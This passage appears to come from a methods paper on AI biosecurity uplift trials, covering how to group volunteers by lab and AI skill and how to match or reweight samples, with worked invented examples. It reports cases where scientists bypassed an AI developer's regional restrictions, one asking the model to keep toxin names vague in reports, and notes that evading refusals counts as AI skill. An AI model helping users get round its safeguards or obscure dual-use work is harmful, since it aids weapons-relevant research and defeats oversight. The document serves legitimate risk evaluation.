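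Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. These claims rest mostly on reasoning rather than trial results, but they suggest that recruiters shouldn't put a chemist and a virologist in the same group just because both have PhDs.

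Degrees are also a rough guide to laboratory ability. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, write about the know-how that people pick up through experience and find hard to put into words. With their colleagues at SecureBio, they sort it by how long it takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
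| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

These times are experienced scientists' estimates, but they suggest sensible places to divide candidates. Beginners would still have to learn the basic techniques. Half-trained people could follow a written procedure and recognise common failures, and experts could also diagnose unfamiliar ones. If AI is good at explaining common failures but poor at diagnosing unfamiliar ones, its effect should differ between these groups.

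The number of groups has to stay small, but each added trait multiplies it. Three levels of biological skill and two levels of AI skill make six groups. Adding two levels of programming ability makes 12. Each group needs people in both arms, so 150 participants would leave about six per arm in each group. Researchers can still record other traits and use them in the analysis without recruiting by them.

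Some modeled attackers are teams. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a threat model may concern help to a group or institution, and Chan and colleagues note that groups can pool their skills and equipment. A trial for such attackers would have to recruit teams and define its recruitment groups by the mix of people in each team, such as one expert with two beginners. It would also need many more people, since each team gives only one result.

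### Measuring a volunteer's skill

The simplest way to place candidates in skill groups is to ask about their experience. But people differ in how they judge their own ability, and candidates who want a paid place may give whatever answer they think will qualify them. Coursework is easier to verify because recruiters can ask for a transcript. Still, two people who passed the same course may remember very different amounts of it, and one may never have worked in a laboratory.

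A short practical test would measure ability more directly. Candidates could follow a simple, harmless procedure and look for mistakes in a written one. The test would take staff time and laboratory space, and give everyone a little practice before the trial. Researchers would have to run it before giving anyone access to the AI, because using the AI might change the skill being tested.

Recruiting participants from convenient sources can cause problems that these measures miss. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports interviewees' concerns that organisations may end up recruiting their own employees or only people with security clearances. An AI company's employee with no biology training would count as a beginner by coursework, but might be much better at using AI than most attackers. People with clearances may know more about weapons than their degrees suggest. Colleagues may also help each other during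 the trial.

Putting people in the wrong groups makes the groups look more alike than they are. In the first section's invented example, AI raised success by 30 percentage points among the half-trained and by two among beginners. Suppose 20% of the people whom recruiters label half-trained are really beginners, and 10% of those they label beginners are really half-trained. The measured effects would be:

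half-trained: (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 2) = 24.4 points

beginners: (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 30) = 4.8 points

The difference between the groups falls from 28 points to 19.6. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b), where a and b are the proportions of wrongly labelled people in the two groups. Here that factor is 0.7. Researchers would need about twice as many participants to detect the smaller difference.

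The mislabelling also lowers the overall estimate. The modeled attackers in that example were 30% beginners, 50% half-trained and 20% experts, and their true average uplift was 16 points. With the mislabelled groups, the trial's estimate would be 14. Enrolling more people would not correct this error, because the new recruits would be mislabelled at the same rate.

### Skill with AI

Skill with AI is a good candidate for a second trait because it affects how much help people get from a model. Practitioners whose advice appears in *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, while some rely on it too much and forget that they can also search the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most uplift studies to recruit college students, who are likely to know AI systems already, so a typical sample may contain few people who use AI badly.

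Researchers can recruit people with different levels of AI skill or train everyone to a similar level. Training is simpler because it doesn't add groups. Most of the practitioners favoured training or previous experience when the aim is to measure the most a model could do. But a trial that trains everyone can't show how much the model would help an attacker who never learns to use it well. If only the AI arm gets training, its participants might also learn some biology, which would exaggerate AI's effect. Giving both arms the same lessons avoids this.

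Researchers recruiting by AI skill need a better measure than how often someone uses a chatbot, because a person can use one every day without learning to check its answers. Recruiters could instead give candidates a harmless problem to work through with an AI system that sometimes gives wrong advice, and record whether they notice the errors. If the trial leaves the model's safeguards on, the relevant skill also includes getting round refusals, which few students will have practised.

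### Traits that recruiters can't match

Recruiters can't select participants who want to kill people, but they can try to make participants care about succeeding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends base pay that suits participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Money may get people to work hard for a few weeks, but it is unlikely to produce the commitment of someone who has built their life around a cause.

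Persistence is difficult to represent through recruitment for a similar reason. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, making the size of the AI arm about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 5%, an attacker who kept failing would make 20 attempts on average, so the arm would need about 20 people. Presumably the 20 volunteers represent 20 attempts by one attacker, but they do so poorly because each volunteer starts from nothing, while the attacker would learn from earlier failures.

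Secrecy is even harder to reproduce. An attacker has to hide purchases, avoid suspicious questions and work without colleagues who might report them. Participants in a laboratory trial have proper equipment and, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, researchers must watch them directly for safety and to collect data. Amazon instead accounted for secrecy in the scoring, by having experts on terrorism, organised crime and security estimate how likely the authorities were to stop each plan at each stage. This is sensible for written plans, but it replaces the participant's behaviour with an expert's guess about it.

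### Giving each group a share

A group's share of attackers depends on how many people are in it and how likely each of them is to attempt an attack:

W_h = (N_h × p_h) / sum of (N × p) over all groups

Here N_h is the number of people in skill group h and p_h is the probability that one of them tries. Censuses and education statistics can give a reasonable estimate of N_h, but any estimate of p_h is close to guesswork.

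This example uses an invented population of a million people. If everyone is equally likely to attempt an attack, the attackers have the same skill mix as the population. But people with training might be more likely to try, because the idea is more likely to occur to them or seem feasible. The last column assumes that half-trained people and experts are each ten times as likely to try as beginners.

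| Skill group | Number of people | Share of attackers if equally likely to try | Share if training makes people ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 950,000 | 95% | 65.5% |
| Half-trained | 45,000 | 4.5% | 31% |
| Experts | 5,000 | 0.5% | 3.4% |

If AI again adds 30 points for the half-trained and two for everyone else, the average uplift among attackers is 3.3 points in the first case and 10.7 in the second. An assumption that no uplift trial can check more than triples the estimate.

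Records of past plots are the closest thing to evidence about attackers' training. Gupta and colleagues used a database of incidents that contains 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Even if researchers knew every plotter's training and the plots were a random sample of future attacks, the estimated share for a group that made up half of the plotters would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The sample is far from random, since it leaves out plots that nobody discovered. AI could also change who attempts an attack. Someone who would once have given up for lack of skill may go ahead if a chatbot makes the task look possible, and records of past plots contain no information about such people.

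### Beginners or trained people?

The first argument for concentrating on beginners is that there are so many of them. In the example where everyone is equally likely to try, beginners account for 58% of the extra successes that AI produces, even though AI raises each beginner's chances by only two percentage points. Experts are rare, and many have little need for a chatbot.

Beginners may also be closer to being dangerous than their inexperience suggests. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that a novice can learn these in weeks. They note that about 131,500 people earned degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, compete in a contest to engineer living systems. These figures show that the skills are common, but most of those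 people had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone learning alone, who might use AI in place of a teacher.

On the other hand, a little help may decide the outcome mainly for trained people. If half-trained people are ten times as likely to try, they account for 87% of the extra successes in the example. Past attacks give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with graduate training in science, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Such people might have succeeded with better advice. US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

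People with training may also do more damage when they succeed. If a successful attack by a half-trained person did ten times as much harm as one by a beginner, half-trained people would account for most of the added harm even if everyone were equally likely to try. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states may gain relatively little from AI because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter a great deal when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

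Another reason to test trained people is that those who can spot a model's mistakes may find it useful well before it can guide a beginner through a whole process. If so, developers who wait for uplift among novices will learn of the risk late.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence from outside trials, describing five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could help either medicine or weapons development. Some studied how viruses spread, cause disease or evade the immune system, and others studied venoms and toxins. The scientists had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and one asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build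 biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of their aims.

The amount of help varied widely. In one case, safeguards on the stronger models restricted a researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest, which Anthropic judged to have given limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another, someone used the more capable Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The safeguards did little to block the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. A developer that tests only novices could likewise overlook users with more expertise.

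Recruiters can't use these cases to estimate what share of attackers are scientists. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, and a beginner whom the safeguards stopped at the first question would have left much less to investigate than a scientist who exchanged thousands of messages. Anthropic also could not observe what the same researchers would have achieved without Claude. Still, the cases make it hard to justify leaving experts out of a profile meant to cover all attackers. The models are also improving. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5, a newer model, could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

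More trials could settle part of this dispute by measuring how much AI helps volunteers at each level of expertise, but they can't measure how many people at each level would attempt an attack. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each level, which would let readers apply their own estimates of the share of attackers at each level to the same results.

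## Is it better to match the sample at recruitment or to reweight it afterwards?

Recruiting a sample that matches the modeled attackers takes more work than reweighting, and its main advantage is precision. When most volunteers are beginners and most modeled attackers are not, a reweighted estimate depends on a handful of trained people, and researchers may need several times as many participants to make it as precise as a matched one. As long as every skill group is in the sample, both methods estimate the same average, so neither is less biased. Reweighting is more flexible, because once a trial has reported uplift for each skill group, anyone can reweight the results in minutes to fit their own view of who might attack, and do it again if the modeled attacker changes.

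Statisticians who work on clinical trials generally prefer to match the sample at recruitment. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes good study design as the best solution and later corrections as a substitute or supplement. Ling and colleagues agree, but would still reweight when matching isn't feasible, when there are several target populations, or when the target changes over time. Uplift trials can easily meet all three conditions.

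### Two samples of 160 people

The following example is invented, and its numbers differ from those in the first section.

| Skill group | Share of volunteers (q_h) | Share of modeled attackers (W_h) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Middle | 15% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| High | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

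The average effect is 4.9 percentage points among volunteers and 11.9 among modeled attackers. Suppose a trial has 160 places, with each skill group split evenly between the arms. Researchers could accept volunteers regardless of skill, enrolling 128 low-skill, 24 middle-skill and eight high-skill participants, and then reweight the results to match the attacker profile. Or they could recruit to match that profile from the start, enrolling 32 low-skill, 80 middle-skill and 48 high-skill participants.

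To compare the two, start with a single skill group of n_h people. A yes-or-no result with probability p of success has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over the n_h/2 people in one arm divides that by n_h/2. The group's effect is the difference between two independent averages, so their variances add:

variance of one group's effect = 2S_h² / n_h, where S_h² = p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)

Here p1 and p0 are the group's chances of success with and without AI. The transported estimate multiplies each group's effect by W_h, which multiplies its variance by W_h². The groups are independent of one another, so

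variance of the transported estimate = sum over skill groups of W_h² × 2S_h² / n_h

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Strategy to select most efficient RCT samples based on observational data* (Shi and Lin, 2022) derives a more general version that allows arms of unequal size. The formula is the same for matching and reweighting, and only the n_h differ. The table gives each group's contribution to the variance in squared percentage points.

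| Skill group | S_h² | Volunteer sample: people | Contribution to variance | Matched sample: people | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.058 | 128 | 0.4 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 0.400 | 24 | 83.3 | 80 | 25.0 |
| High | 0.468 | 8 | 105.2 | 48 | 17.5 |
| Total | | 160 | 188.9 | 160 | 44.0 |

The standard error is 13.7 points for the reweighted volunteers and 6.6 for the matched sample. Even if the reweighted estimate were exactly right, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −15 to +39 points.

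More than half of the reweighted estimate's variance comes from the eight high-skill participants, four in each arm. One more success among the four in the AI arm would raise the group's measured effect by 25 points and the overall estimate by 7.5. In the matched sample, one more success among the 24 high-skill participants with AI would raise the overall estimate by 1.25 points.

Researchers may also find the 13.7 hard to recognise, because they have to estimate S_h² from the trial's own data. There is nearly a one in five chance that all four high-skill people in the AI arm succeed or all four fail. The usual formula would then give their success rate a standard error of zero.

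### Numbers and costs

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold if its standard error is about the effect divided by 2.8. For an effect of 11.9 points, that requires about 1,675 people in a reweighted volunteer sample or 390 in a matched one.

The larger trial would have about 335 middle- and high-skill participants, compared with 312 in the smaller one. It would also have 1,262 more beginners, but they would add almost nothing to the precision of the estimate because most of them fail with or without AI.

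Matching moves much of the cost from running the trial to finding participants. If 5% of volunteers are highly skilled, recruiters would have to screen about 2,340 people to fill the 117 high-skill places, and turn most of the others away. Matching would probably still cost less for a trial like Active Site's, in which each participant did eight weeks of supervised laboratory work. Both designs require measuring skill, so in this example reweighting would be cheaper only if screening a candidate cost almost twice as much as putting one through the trial. Reweighting could be cheaper if the trial were a short online quiz and the screening were a practical laboratory test, or if trained people wanted much higher pay.

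Large technology companies have less reason to match. *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Netflix found stratified sampling before assignment worked poorly in its live systems, and that it corrects the results afterwards instead. But a streaming service can run an experiment on far more people than a laboratory can, so losing some precision matters less.

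### How many people is a reweighted sample worth?

The variance of the reweighted estimate is 4.3 times that of the matched one, so its 160 participants are worth about 37 recruited to profile. This is the effective sample size. Researchers seldom know S_h² before a trial, but they can approximate the effective sample size from the weights alone, using a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

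effective sample size ≈ (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Each participant's weight is W_h/q_h, which is 0.25 in the low group, 3.33 in the middle group and 6 in the high group. The weights add up to 160 and their squares to about 563, so the formula gives 160²/563, or about 45.

Kish's formula overstates the effective sample size here because it assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) states the same condition for relating uneven weights to the variance of an estimate. In the example, low-skill participants nearly always fail, so their results vary little. The volunteer sample has far too many of them and too few people from the groups whose results vary most. If the outcome variance S_h² were the same in all three groups, the exact calculation would also give 45.

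The 2023 paper on the survey-weighting package *balance* describes the assumption as "haphazard" weights, meaning weights unrelated to the outcome. In an uplift trial, the weights are almost certainly related to the outcome, since researchers choose the skill groups because skill affects success.

The gap can leave a planned study too small. The ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one is called the design effect. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) estimates it before a weighted study, using a version of Kish's formula that omits a term that depends on the outcomes. With Kish's design effect of 3.5, researchers would multiply the 390 people in the matched trial by 3.5 and plan for about 1,370, which is about 300 too few.

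### When reweighting makes the estimate worse

Researchers could also leave the volunteer sample unweighted. Its average would be about seven points too low, but its standard error would be only 4.0 points. The typical error from both sources (the square root of the average squared error) would be 8.1 points, compared with 13.7 after reweighting. With 160 people, the unweighted estimate would therefore usually be closer to the truth. Reweighting becomes more accurate once the sample reaches about 560 people.

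The uncorrected estimate is still dangerous to rely on, because it is too low on average and its confidence interval doesn't account for this bias. A 95% interval would include the true effect of 11.9 points only about 58% of the time.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses an effective sample size, derived by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, that accounts for bias as well as chance error. By a similar calculation, the 160 unweighted volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as 107 people recruited to profile would. Adding volunteers would not remove the seven-point bias, so even a million of them would do no better than about 142 people recruited to profile.

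Weighting a sample after recruitment can make estimates less precise. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) analysed 92 experiments embedded in political surveys by the polling company YouGov. Weighting the respondents to represent the population raised the standard error by 32% on average and reduced the number of experiments with a statistically significant effect from 65 to 52. Weighted and unweighted estimates didn't differ by more than chance would explain, so weighting reduced precision in these experiments with little benefit.

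This is a poor guide to how biased an unweighted uplift trial would be, because YouGov's samples were already broadly representative and the political effects apparently had little connection to the weights. When Miratrix and colleagues simulated a population in which effects and weights were strongly related, the unweighted estimate was 40.4 against a true value of 32.6, and its 95% interval included the true value only 30% of the time.

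Medical trials can differ more from their target populations. Ling and colleagues discuss a study in which other researchers reweighted ten trials of addiction treatments so that the participants resembled patients at treatment centres across the United States. The standard error rose in eight of the ten trials and more than doubled in four. Three trials had found a significant effect in their own participants, but none of those effects remained significant after reweighting. Two other trials showed a significant effect only after reweighting.

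One way to reduce the precision lost to weighting is to cap the largest weights. In the example, a cap of 3 would reduce the standard error from 13.7 to 12.1 points. It would also change the profile to roughly 25% low, 56% middle and 19% high, making the estimate 0.8 points too high. The cap is reasonable when the sample is this small, but the researchers should report the profile they actually used.

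Another option is to fit a statistical model that predicts success from skill and AI access, and then apply it to the attacker profile. In simulations that Ling and colleagues review, this gave more precise estimates than weighting when the model was correct, because it uses data from people at other skill levels to help estimate the effect among the few experts. If AI's effect rises and then falls with skill, as it does in the example, a model that assumes a straight line will misestimate the effect for experts.

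### Skill groups with nobody in them

If no high-skill people volunteer, there are no high-skill results to reweight. *Generalizing trial findings using nested trial designs with sub-sampling of non-randomized individuals* (Dahabreh, Hernán and colleagues, 2019) requires every kind of person in the target population to have some chance of taking part in the trial. Its variance formula divides by that chance, so a group that is very unlikely to take part can make the estimate extremely imprecise even if a few members enrol.

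Researchers with an empty group have several options, all of them unsatisfactory:

- They can drop the group from the target. Among the low- and middle-skill attackers who remain, the average effect is 14.9 points. That is a correct answer about 70% of the attackers, but it isn't the 11.9 that applies to all of them. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a milder version, which changes the target population on some traits and keeps it fixed on others.
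- They can borrow from the nearest group. Shi and Lin describe an estimator that does this when groups have a natural order. If the researchers assume that experts gain the same 20 points as the middle group, the estimate rises to 16.4.
- They can report a range. The other two groups contribute 10.4 points to the average. If the effect among experts could be anything from zero to 40 points, the average for all attackers lies between 10.4 and 22.4.

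Recruiting even 20 or 30 experts would replace the assumption with a rough measurement, which no later analysis can do.

### Traits that nobody measured

Both methods correct only for the traits that define the skill groups. Suppose half of the middle-skill volunteers are good at using AI and gain 30 points from it, while the other half gain 10, for the average of 20 points used in the example. If only a quarter of middle-skill attackers are good at using AI, middle-skill attackers gain 15 points on average, and the true average for all attackers is 9.4. A matched sample and a reweighted one would both give 11.9, unless the way recruiters found the additional middle-skill people happened to change the share who are good at using AI.

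Enrolling more people would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. *Re-randomization-probability weighting for population-adjusted comparisons of maintenance outcomes across trial designs* (2026) includes a simulation in which the weights matched patients on age, sex and previous treatment but left out disease severity, which influenced how well the treatment worked. The estimated difference in response rates was 7.3 percentage points too high on average, about twice the size of its random error. With the correct weights, the bias was about 0.1 points.

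Miratrix and colleagues point out that if only people susceptible to a treatment join a study, the estimate for the population will be too high, and the measured traits may not reveal the bias. An uplift trial would have this problem if it attracted people who enjoy working with chatbots.

If researchers measured a trait in participants but don't know how common it is among attackers, they can calculate the result under a range of assumptions. Ling and colleagues strongly recommend this approach and say few applied studies have adopted it. In the example, if the share of middle-skill attackers who are good at using AI could be anything from none to all, the average effect lies between 6.9 and 16.9 points. That range is wide, but it's much more useful than an unexplained 11.9, so researchers have a reason to test every participant's skill with AI even if they don't recruit by it.

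### When the attacker profile changes

Trials take months, and opinions about attackers may change in the meantime. New intelligence might suggest that most would-be attackers are beginners, or the release of a new AI model might lead people with no training to try. If the analysts revise the attacker shares to 70% low, 25% middle and 5% high, the average effect among attackers falls from 11.9 to 6.7 percentage points. Researchers can reweight any finished trial to the new profile, including one that recruited to match the old profile. The table gives the standard error in each case, in percentage points.

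| Sample of 160 (low, middle, high) | First profile (20%, 50%, 30%) | Revised profile (70%, 25%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers as they came (128, 24, 8) | 13.7 | 5.3 |
| Matched to the first profile (32, 80, 48) | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Matched to the revised profile (112, 40, 8) | 12.5 | 4.5 |

Under the revised profile, the sample matched to the first profile has an error of 5.0 points, hardly better than the 5.3 from ordinary volunteers. The attackers in the revised profile resemble the volunteers, so there is little mismatch to correct. If the revised profile had been the right one from the start, the extra recruitment would have reduced the error very little.

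The reverse mistake, recruiting mostly beginners and later learning that attackers are better trained, is much worse. It leaves an error of 12.5 points, almost as large as if the team hadn't matched at all. Enrolling more trained people than the current profile calls for reduces this risk. If the profile turns out to contain mostly beginners, the researchers lose little precision, because results among beginners vary little.

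Dang and colleagues also found that planning with the wrong shares can make estimates only slightly less accurate. They simulated a method that sets the size of each group using its share of the target population and how much its results vary, and judged it by how precisely it estimated the effect in each group. Replacing the true shares with completely uninformative ones increased the average squared error by about 7%. However, the method still used correct information about which groups had the most variable results, and in that simulation those groups were also the most common in the target population. Researchers planning an uplift trial may not know which groups' results vary most.

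Ling and colleagues describe an index, from 0 to 1, of how closely a sample resembles its target. For skill groups, it is the sum of √(W_h × q_h). The volunteers score 0.99 against the revised profile and just under 0.8 against the first one. The lower score is at the top of the "medium" band, where the guidance is to expect some bias and larger standard errors. But in this example it comes with a loss of more than three-quarters of the effective sample, so researchers should calculate the standard error rather than rely on the label.

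Reweighting also lets people who disagree about what attackers are like use the same trial. For example, a reader who thinks that 20% of attackers are experts could reweight OpenAI's 2024 results for experts and students to get an average gain in accuracy of 0.38 points, while one who thinks that 80% are experts would get 0.75. They can do this only because OpenAI reported the two groups separately. Neither figure is reliable, because the study was small and the groups used different versions of the model.

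The same freedom makes it easy to choose a convenient answer. In the invented example, a developer could get any figure between 2 and 20 points by picking the attacker profile after seeing the results. Researchers can prevent this by publishing their main profile before the trial begins and labelling any later ones as additions. They should also report the number of people and successes in each arm for every skill group, so that readers can calculate the reweighted estimate and its standard error from these counts.

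### Testing only one group

A small trial may do better not to match the attacker profile at all. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, study pilot trials in which a significance test decides whether a treatment goes on to a larger trial. They find that the best pilot has the same mix of people as the target population when the budget is large, but recruits from a single group when the budget is very small. The best group depends on how large the effect is likely to be there, how well that effect predicts the effect in the target population, and how much recruitment costs.

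The invented example shows why. With 160 participants from the middle group alone, the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting AI's effect, compared with 43% for the matched sample and 14% for the reweighted volunteers. Including groups that gain little makes the average effect smaller, and a small trial is less likely to detect a smaller effect.

A developer that wants an early warning could reasonably test one group first and run a matched trial if it finds an effect. But it would have to know which group gains most, and existing trials don't settle that. If it chose the low-skill group, it would have little more than a one in ten chance of detecting an effect, and it might release the model without a second trial. A result from one group also doesn't estimate the effect for attackers in general. Li and colleagues consider treatments that researchers hope will benefit people,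 so they judge a pilot by the improvement it eventually brings about. For a dangerous capability, missing an effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm, which makes the choice of group riskier.

### Doing both

Researchers can match the sample at recruitment and also reweight it afterwards. Recruiters will rarely fill every group exactly, and reweighting can correct the remaining mismatch. Suppose they aim for 32 low-skill, 80 middle-skill and 48 high-skill participants, but find only 30 high-skill people and fill the empty places with low-skill ones. After reweighting, the standard error is 7.3 points. It would have been 6.6 with a perfect match and 13.7 if they had taken volunteers as they came, so imperfect matching still achieves most of the reduction in standard error.

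Some trials enrol an unrepresentative sample on purpose. *Analyzing cluster randomized trials designed to support generalizable inferences* (Robertson, Steingrimsson and Dahabreh, 2022) describes a design for vaccine trials in US nursing homes, in which researchers oversample certain kinds of home and later weight the results to represent all eligible homes. The researchers know each home's chance of selection because they set it, using a complete list of homes. In the paper's simulations, several methods of analysis had little bias but differed markedly in precision, and the best ones also used information about what predicts the outcome. Uplift researchers can oversample and weight in the same way, but they have no list of attackers to sample from, and volunteers within each skill group still choose whether to take part.

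Stratified randomization improves the precision of both designs. The standard errors in the example assume that each group is split evenly between the arms. If researchers instead randomized all 160 people together and compared the weighted average of each arm, chance differences in skill between the arms would raise the standard error from 13.7 to about 15 points for the volunteer sample and from 6.6 to about 7.4 for the matched one. The even split therefore reduces the variance by 17% and 20%, respectively. In *Model-Robust Inference for Clinical Trials that Improve Precision by Stratified Randomization*, Wang, Susukida and colleagues (2019) found that combining stratified randomization with statistical adjustment for participants' traits reduced the variance by 1% to 36% in three trials of addiction treatments.

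Researchers can apply the same idea to traits they don't recruit by, such as experience with AI. *Designing Transportable Experiments Under S-Admissability* (Phan, Arbour and colleagues, 2020) proposes repeating the random assignment until the two arms resemble each other after weighting to the target population. An imbalance among eight highly weighted experts then counts for more than an imbalance among 128 beginners. For a finished trial, *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) recommends checking the balance between the arms and adjusting for any differences before weighting the sample to the target.

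Researchers who plan to reweight don't need to recruit a sample that matches the attacker profile exactly. Shi and Lin show that enrolling more people from groups with unpredictable results can give a more precise average than a perfect match.

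## How many participants should come from each skill group?

Researchers who want one estimate for all modeled attackers can start by recruiting from each skill group in proportion to its share of attackers. They can make the estimate slightly more precise by moving places from groups with predictable results to groups with varied results, using a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The gain is usually small compared with the loss from a badly unbalanced sample. Researchers who mainly want to know whether AI helps anyone should enrol many more near-threshold participants, then weight the results before applying them to attackers.

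### Dividing 160 places

The modeled attackers in the previous section's example were 20% low-skill, 50% middle-skill and 30% high-skill. In proportion to those shares, 160 places become 32, 80 and 48. Equal numbers would be 53 or 54 from each group. Neyman's rule gives:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / sum of (W × S) over all groups

S_h is the standard deviation of outcomes in group h, the square root of the variance S_h² from the previous section. It measures how much results vary within the group. Neyman developed the rule for surveys. *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (2021) gives his version, which uses each group's size in the population. Dang and colleagues credit Shi and Lin with the version for trials whose participants differ from the target population.

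Adding one person to group h lowers the variance of the overall estimate by about 2W_h²S_h²/n_h². Moving a place from a group where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger improves the estimate. No move helps once the reduction is the same in every group, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. *TS-Neyman* (2026) shows that researchers can find the best whole numbers by assigning places one at a time, each to the group where it reduces the variance most.

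In the example, S_h is 0.24 for the low-skill group, 0.63 for the middle and 0.68 for the high. The last column of the table gives the number of people each mix would need to be as precise as the Neyman allocation with 160 people.

| Allocation | Low | Middle | High | Standard error | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman's optimum | 14 | 88 | 58 | 6.4 points | 160 |
| Proportional to attackers | 32 | 80 | 48 | 6.6 points | 174 |
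| Equal numbers | 53 | 53 | 54 | 7.4 points | 214 |
| Volunteers as they came | 128 | 24 | 8 | 13.7 points | 745 |

A short formula explains the pattern. If a_h is the share of places a group gets and a_h* is its optimal share, the variance exceeds the minimum by this fraction:

sum over skill groups of (a_h − a_h*)² / a_h

Small departures from the optimum add little variance because the formula squares them. It also divides by a_h, so leaving a group with very few people adds a lot. More than half of the excess variance in the volunteer sample comes from giving the high-skill group 5% of the places instead of 36%.

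Proportional numbers work well here partly because the outcome is either success or failure. Within one arm, the outcome's standard deviation is 0.5 when the chance of success is 50%, and still 0.4 when it is 20% or 80%. It is much smaller only when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. Neyman's rule therefore changes the numbers little except in groups like the beginners, who almost always fail.

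Cutting the beginners to 14 is risky because researchers have to guess S_h before the trial. Suppose a new model raises beginners' success from 2% to 40% instead of to 4%. Their results then vary much more, and the supposedly optimal allocation gives a standard error of 7.2 points, compared with 7.0 for proportional allocation. Setting a minimum group size reduces this risk and adds little error. Under the original guesses, requiring at least 20 beginners raises the standard error only from 6.37 to 6.41 points. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) includes both minimum and maximum group sizes in its formulation.

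Equal numbers are a reasonable choice for comparing groups whose results vary about equally. In this example, proportional numbers give a more precise comparison of the middle- and high-skill effects. The standard error of the difference is 17.2 points with proportional numbers and 18.0 with equal ones, because equal numbers put more people in the group whose results vary least.

Estimating the effect in each group precisely requires a different allocation from estimating the overall average precisely. Dang and colleagues give an example in which one group makes up 80% of the target population and the other makes up 20%, but the smaller group's results have four times the standard deviation. To estimate both groups' effects well, with errors weighted by each group's share of the target population, they would give the smaller group two-thirds of the places. For the overall average, Neyman's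 rule would give each group half.

### When some participants cost more

Experts usually cost more to find and pay than students. If a person in group h costs c_h, researchers should compare the reduction in variance per unit of money instead of per person, which means dividing 2W_h²S_h²/n_h² by c_h. Setting the result equal across groups gives:

n_h proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h

The square root keeps the adjustment moderate. A group that costs six times as much per person gets about 40% as many places as it otherwise would.

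Suppose low-, middle- and high-skill participants cost 1, 2 and 6 units each. Neyman's optimum of 14, 88 and 58 people then costs 538 units and gives a standard error of 6.4 points. For the same money, the cost-based rule enrols about 26, 121 and 45 people (192 in all) and lowers the standard error to 6.1 points. Proportional allocation, which copies the attacker shares, would enrol about 36, 90 and 53 on that budget. Its standard error would be 6.3 points, slightly better than that of Neyman's optimum, which ignores cost.

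Changing the split between the arms achieves even less. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) gives a version of Neyman's rule that also puts more people in whichever arm has the more variable results. With 160 people, it would reduce the standard error in the example from 6.37 to 6.34 points. Researchers would gain more by recruiting enough middle- and high-skill people, since the volunteer sample's standard error is nearly twice that of a sample with equal numbers from each group and more than twice that of the other two allocations in the table.

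### Neyman's rule and near-threshold participants

As an earlier section explained, the same boost in odds adds the most percentage points for near-threshold participants. A logistic curve, a common way to relate skill to success, shows where the gain peaks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose AI moves everyone up the skill scale by the same amount, enough to triple their odds of success.

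| Unaided chance | Chance with AI | Gain | S_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 points | 0.27 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 0.53 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 points | 0.66 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 0.66 |
| 75% | 90% | 15 points | 0.53 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 0.35 |

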